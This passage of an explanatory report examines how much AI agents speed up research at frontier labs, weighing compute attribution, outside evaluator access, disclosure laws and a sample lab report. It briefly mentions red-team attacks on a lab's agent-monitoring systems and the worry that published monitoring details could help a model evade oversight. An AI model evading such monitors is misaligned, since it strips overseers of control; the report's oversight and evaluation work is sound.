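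The estimate assumes that AI accounts for the whole doubling. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, as METR guessed, software progress due to AI is 2.2 times as fast instead of 2.5, and the uplift before Cotra's last step falls from about 6 to about 5. The estimate depends more on a second assumption, that experiment compute grew no faster than it used to.

### Who gets the credit for extra chips

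Tadepalli argues that this second assumption is wrong, because better agents give a lab a reason to buy more chips. If researchers can program four times as many experiments, there are more good experiments to run on each additional chip. If buying more chips doesn't raise their price, the profitable response is to increase experiment compute fourfold too.

In Greenblatt's formula, the pace then rises by the full factor of four, with 55 per cent of the increase attributed to AI and 45 per cent to chips. Barlark explains how Tadepalli applies this split to METR's estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI then accounts for 55 per cent of the 80, which is 44 per cent of the whole. Chips account for 36 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent is still unexplained.

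Because the effects of agents and chips multiply, the share of the gain credited to each depends on the method used. In the earlier example, a fourfold uplift and a doubling of chips make software progress 2.9 times as fast. If the agents are counted first, they raise the pace from 1 to 2.14, which is 59 per cent of the total gain. If the chips are counted first, the agents raise it from 1.37 to 2.93, or 81 per cent. Using logarithms gives the agents 71 per cent in either order, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Tadepalli's split of 55 to 45 also uses logarithms.

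AI's share therefore depends mainly on how far the lab raised its research compute above the old trend. For an uplift of four:

| Growth in experiment compute | Pace of software progress | AI's share of the combined effect | AI's share of all acceleration, if the two together explain 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 times | 55 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 2 times | 2.9 times | 71 per cent | 57 per cent |
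| 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 81 per cent | 65 per cent |
| None | 2.1 times | 100 per cent | 80 per cent |

AI's share falls below half only if compute grew at least 2.8-fold in response to the fourfold uplift. Tadepalli expects a response that large, but concedes that chips probably become more expensive as a lab buys more. By Barlark's figures, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute for AI to account for 80 per cent of the combined effect. In that case, Anthropic would have made less than a third of the adjustment that is best when chips have a constant price. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a frontier lab would still be so far off after a year, since dividing up compute is one of its most important decisions.

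That may underestimate how hard it is to find chips quickly. Customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If research took all the rest, cutting off every customer would have increased research compute by no more than half. Increasing experiments by more than that would have required getting new chips or using fewer for final training runs.

Another way to defend the 80 per cent figure is to give researchers' work nearly all the weight in the formula, say 90 per cent. Tadepalli calls this implausible, because labs spend less on staff than on research compute. If a lab spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes, the weight on researchers' work would be below 55 per cent. The argument is reasonable, but a lab may pay its researchers much less than they contribute, in which case the salary bill would understate their weight.

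METR's published statements do not settle how much of the faster progress is due to AI. Tadepalli notes that ruling out *training* compute as the cause does not rule out compute for experiments. Tadepalli's charitable interpretation is that METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra chips because the chips became useful only once AI could supply enough experiments to run on them.

On that interpretation, the disagreement is partly over which question to answer. Without better agents, Anthropic might have had neither the extra experiments nor a reason to buy chips for them, in which case AI caused the whole gain. But the same agents would have produced much less at a company that couldn't buy chips. METR's answer is therefore suitable for judging whether AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, but estimating what the model could do for a thief with a few rented machines requires the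 smaller figure. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, and 44 per cent could still qualify.

Extra chips would also make Cotra's tenfold uplift unnecessary. If experiment compute rises in step with researchers' output, an uplift of 2.5 makes software progress 2.5 times as fast, which is enough to double progress overall. Kwa's central estimate from the code figures is also 2.5. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Kwa used data from the spring while METR measured progress up to October, and because Cotra's point about harder ideas would still raise the uplift needed over time. Even so, the doubling and the code output are easier to reconcile if Anthropic bought a lot more chips for research.

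### Records that would decide it

Each of these results rests largely on one number that Anthropic could look up or measure, and that outsiders have to guess.

| Result | What it mainly depends on | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa: uplift of about 2.5 | Coding took half of researchers' time, and the new code is nearly as useful per line as the old | Records of how staff spend their time, and a review of a random sample of merged code |
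| Greenblatt: doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3 | The exponents, and the share of progress due to software | Results from teams whose compute changed while their staff and agents stayed the same |
| Cotra: uplift of perhaps 10 | AI caused the doubling, and experiment compute stayed on trend | Monthly experiment compute since 2024 |
| Tadepalli: AI's share is below half | Experiment compute grew in proportion to uplift | The same monthly figures, with the cost of obtaining more chips |

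The monthly figures for experiment compute would resolve the most uncertainty. If Anthropic's experiment compute followed its earlier trend, Tadepalli's correction would be unnecessary. If it rose to three or four times that trend after October 2025, Cotra's estimate would be much too high. The figures would need to separate experiments from final training runs and from the compute used to run the agents.

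Anthropic's first snapshot of how it allocates compute covers the week of 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent of the company's research compute that week. One week can't show a trend, and this figure doesn't measure AI's share of the progress, since AI also helps with experiments that people lead.

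The exponents are harder to estimate, because a lab normally gets better agents and more chips at the same time. A lab could separate the two effects by doubling the experiment compute of a few randomly chosen teams for a quarter. If those teams then made progress 37 per cent faster than the others, the exponent on compute would be 0.45, as Greenblatt supposes. A gain of 23 per cent would mean 0.3, and 62 per cent would mean 0.7. To tell these results apart, the lab would need many teams, and it would have to keep the people judging their progress from knowing which teams had the extra compute.

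## What outsiders can see and check

Anthropic has records that could show how much of its faster progress is due to AI, but outsiders can't examine them. Most evidence for the lab baseline has the same weakness, because the lab decides what to measure and publish, and nobody else can repeat the measurement. Fixed tests of public models are easier to check. Kinniment and colleagues based their November 2026 results on public models, so a group that doubted the results could buy access to the same models and run its own tests.

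Supporters of the lab baseline therefore need a way for outsiders to check what labs report. Outsiders get evidence about work inside labs in four main ways, which the table compares with a fixed test.

| Route | Who chooses the data | Who can withhold or redact | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test of a public model | The evaluator | The evaluator, who may keep some tasks private | The result, if they have the tasks |
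| Company's voluntary report | The company | The company, without telling anyone | Whether the figures fit together and match later ones |
| Risk report with outside review | The company, though a reviewer may see more | The company | Whether a reviewer found the argument convincing |
| Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators ask, and the company can refuse | The company, though evaluators may be able to disclose this | The evaluators' account of what they saw |
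| Legal duty to report | The law sets the topics and the company picks the evidence | The company, in what it publishes | The published plan, while regulators also see private summaries |

### From press release to inspection

Chan and Huamani (2026) note in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies. A company can greatly change a figure by choosing what to count. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership puts Claude's share of the company's code at more than 90 per cent, including scripts and experimental code. The share might be different for code that the company keeps and relies on, but outsiders can't calculate it.

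An outside reviewer can at least say when a company's argument is weak, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. METR had seen some of the non-public evidence behind the report but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Some reviews give the company much more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto matters, because readers may never hear about a review that the company blocks.

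Evaluators who work inside a company can ask for information the company did not plan to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The terms of outside access differ from one project to another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on METR's access to four labs. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide what non-public evidence METR published, but it had no editorial control over the public report.

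Inside access is most useful when evaluators can test systems as well as read documents. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which the companies' descriptions of their monitoring could not have revealed. An equivalent test of the lab baseline would let evaluators give an agent a research task on the lab's own cluster. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress did not include such a test.

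### What a lab could count

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Five would be especially useful for understanding lab conditions.

A permission list would describe those conditions most directly. It sets out what AI systems may do at the company and which actions, such as changing production code or starting a training run, need a person's approval. Evaluators could give a test agent the same permissions. But practice may differ from the written rules. For example, a list might require a person to approve every large run, but that person might approve forty requests in ten minutes without reading them. The list also needs a date because permissions can change quickly. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its agents twice in under three weeks in the summer of 2026.

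Researcher time allocation is the share of staff time spent on each activity, such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their work. Software could record this automatically by classifying what is on each researcher's screen. With such records from before AI agents became useful, Kwa would not have had to guess that coding took half of researchers' time. But the software would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and it can't measure how hard people are thinking. A fall in reviewing time is particularly ambiguous, because the agents may be making fewer mistakes or the staff may have stopped looking for them.

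The distribution of compute is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, running its own agents and serving customers. If agents take over more of the research, the company should need more compute to run them relative to what it uses for customers. But this ratio can also rise because customers use less. If a company uses 10 units for its agents and 30 for customers, and customers then cut their use by a third, the ratio rises from 1:3 to 1:2 even though the agents are doing no more research than before. The ratio can also stay the same when agents automate more research, for example if they do twice as much work but each piece takes half the compute.

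The capital share is simpler to calculate, because companies already have the accounts:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80 per cent. If agents let it cut $0.5 billion from staff costs and it spends the money on chips, the share rises to 85 per cent. If it keeps all its staff and spends an extra $2 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 83 per cent without any automation. At companies that already spend most of their research budget on compute, the share can't rise much further and may be a poor indicator of what the agents do.

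Chan and colleagues also propose that companies track defects in work that AI produced, along with who reviewed the work and when the defect was found. This would help readers judge whether a large volume of AI-written code is worth much. But a low defect rate can also result from careless review. If 10 of every 100 AI-written changes are faulty at each of two companies, and reviewers find eight of the faults at one company but only three at the other, the second company will report the lower defect rate.

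Companies would collect almost all of this data themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that a company could understate its automation to avoid government intervention. A company that sells AI agents, or is about to sell shares, may instead have an incentive to overstate it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to gather some of the data by a standard procedure, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Publishing only totals would protect each company's secrets, but an evaluator could not learn from them what any particular lab gives its agents.

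### What the law requires

Three sets of rules already deal with internal use to some extent: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the dates when the two state laws take effect.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
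| Managing risk | Large developers publish a plan that covers catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Companies that sign the Code assess serious risks throughout a model's life |
| Regular reporting | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | The same | A report on each model, including its use in developing or evaluating other models |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

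Both state laws also require a developer to review its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". The EU Code applies only to companies that sign it, but others must still show that they comply with the Act. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that signatories must assess.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds three gaps in these rules. One is that it is unclear what they cover. Neither state law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that two hundred researchers using a new model every day are still only testing it. Both laws require public transparency reports only when a company makes a model available to someone else. The EU Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this includes most internal systems, but nobody has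 tested where the boundary lies.

Another gap arises because companies assess systems at fixed times, but the systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, yet the company can decide that no single change was large enough to report. A quarterly summary will follow, but the system may have changed again by then.

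The state laws still give regulators only summaries, not the underlying test results, and no independent way to check those summaries. New York will at least know which companies to ask, because large developers have to register and renew every two years, but the register doesn't list their internal models. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects employees with certain safety duties who report concerns.

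In the EU, detailed model reports are due when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of safety procedures for systems that stay inside the company. But they also cite a passage in the AI Act that counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If the passage covers internal systems, detailed reports should be due for them too.

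These rules don't require a company to publish the resources its research agents can use. The EU Code comes closest, because it lists access to more tools and an increase in inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it works) as reasons to update a model's report. This reflects a central point of the lab baseline, that the same model can do more with more resources. But the company still judges whether a change is large enough to matter, and the report goes to the European AI Office, not the public.

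### Proposals for fuller reports

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single kind of report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A company would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would assess the means, motive and opportunity for two threats: AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative and employees who misuse them.

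For AI systems, the evidence about means would include scores on AI research tests and measures of what the model contributes to real research. The evidence about opportunity would include the model's permissions and how closely the company monitors it. Readers would see both, but Delaney and colleagues would send the part about employees to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account of a company's defences could help a malicious insider.

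*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for labs about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The questions would cover any model that a lab uses for sensitive work such as AI research, even if the public can use it too. This suits the lab baseline, since a public model may be able to do much more with a lab's private code and computing cluster. Labs would report how long agents usually work without human steering, from seconds to days, and what share of their internal AI use goes to these models. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of AI changed significantly.

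Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not answer everything at once, so they pick out four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards the company has in place
- what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

They chose these questions because they expect the answers to be useful and little burden for companies to provide. The short list would be much less useful to someone trying to reproduce lab conditions, because it omits how much compute the agents use and how long they work alone.

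A company's report can also be false. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only a weak incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold a written statement against them. That deterrent depends on someone finding out the truth, which would probably take a whistleblower, an inspection or a serious accident if the model never leaves the company.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic says it can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It redacted METR's assessment because the details could help rivals go faster.

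Charnock and colleagues describe how disclosure could do harm. Figures on compute might reveal a new training run long before the model's release, and an account of how a lab uses AI might give rivals ideas. Even a vague announcement that one lab had moved a large share of its chips to automated research might make others feel they had to do the same. Details of a monitoring system could help a person or a model evade it. A duty to publish could also discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, for fear of finding something embarrassing.

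They reply that the risk depends on how much a company reveals, when and to whom. It could publish summaries, delay releasing sensitive facts, and give the details to regulators or to evaluators who have agreed to keep them confidential. For example, Anthropic could publish its monthly experiment compute since 2024 as an index, with October 2025 set to 100. Readers could then see whether compute growth had sped up, which Cotra's and Tadepalli's estimates depend on, without learning how many chips the company has. This would not fully protect the company, because rivals could combine the index with the spending figures in Anthropic's share prospectus.

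Regulators in other industries see much that the public does not. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear inspectors, who work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which submit detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. Commercial secrecy is therefore a poor reason for AI labs to refuse all outside access.

But private inspection works best when inspectors know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for inspectors to know this. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could check. If the evidence stays private, others have to rely on the evaluators' judgement, which Cotra considers a poor basis for developing safety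 standards.

The two replies suit different kinds of information. An evaluator working in confidence can check whether agents need approval to start a large run, and most readers would accept the answer. They would find it harder to accept one team's reading of ambiguous data, and much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted is ambiguous. People with other assumptions would need to see that data to challenge the conclusion.

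Labs can also justify secrecy about research methods more easily than secrecy about test conditions. A description of a new training technique could save a rival months of work. A rival would learn much less from knowing that an agent had 200 GPU-hours and an hour of a colleague's time, but readers need that information to interpret the agent's score.

### A sample report

The report below describes a model at an imaginary lab, and all its figures are invented. It would fit on one page. The test has 40 research tasks, each of which takes a skilled person about a day. The model attempts each task five times under each set of conditions.

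| | Fixed test | Inside the lab, July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Public version, released 20 August | Version without refusals, in use by staff since 3 June |
| Work | 40 set tasks with a scoring rule | Tasks that staff chose to delegate |
| Experiment compute | 8 GPU-hours per attempt | 200 GPU-hours for a typical task |
| Money for running agents | $50 per attempt | $1,500 per researcher per day (median) |
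| Agents at once | One | Five per researcher at the daily peak (median) |
| Code and records | Public software only | The lab's training code and past experiments |
| Permissions | Anything within the sandbox | Can start runs of up to 500 GPU-hours, but a person must approve larger runs and changes to the main training code |
| Human help | None | Staff stepped in on 55 per cent of the tasks that agents completed |
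| Success rate | Model 30 per cent, human experts 75 per cent | 40 per cent of delegated day-long tasks completed without help |
| The 40 set tasks with lab resources | Not applicable | 45 per cent alone, 70 per cent with one hour of a researcher's help per attempt |
| Growth in experiment compute | Not applicable | 140, where 100 is the trend before agents became useful |
| Outside checks | Anyone can rerun the 20 public tasks | An evaluator repeated 10 tasks on the lab's cluster and checked the permissions against system logs |
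| Information withheld | Answers to the 20 private tasks | Total compute and details of training methods |

The success rate on the set tasks rises from 30 to 45 per cent with the lab's model, chips, code and tools, so the fixed test understates what the AI can do inside the lab. The sample doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using the version without refusals, because the lab changed the model and its resources at the same time. Testing that version with the fixed test's 8 GPU-hours and public software would separate the two effects.

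An hour of a researcher's help brings the rate to 70 per cent. That is close to the experts' 75 per cent, but the experts had only the test's resources and might also have done better with the lab's resources. The 70 per cent helps show how much the lab's teams can produce, but the results without help are more relevant to the risk from a stolen copy. The 40 per cent for ordinary work isn't directly comparable with either figure, because staff chose which tasks to delegate.

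If this lab also announced that its progress had doubled in speed, the compute index would give readers a reason not to credit AI with the whole increase, since experiment compute was 40 per cent above its old trend. The outside evaluator checked the permissions and repeated some of the tasks, but readers would still have to take the lab's word for the index.
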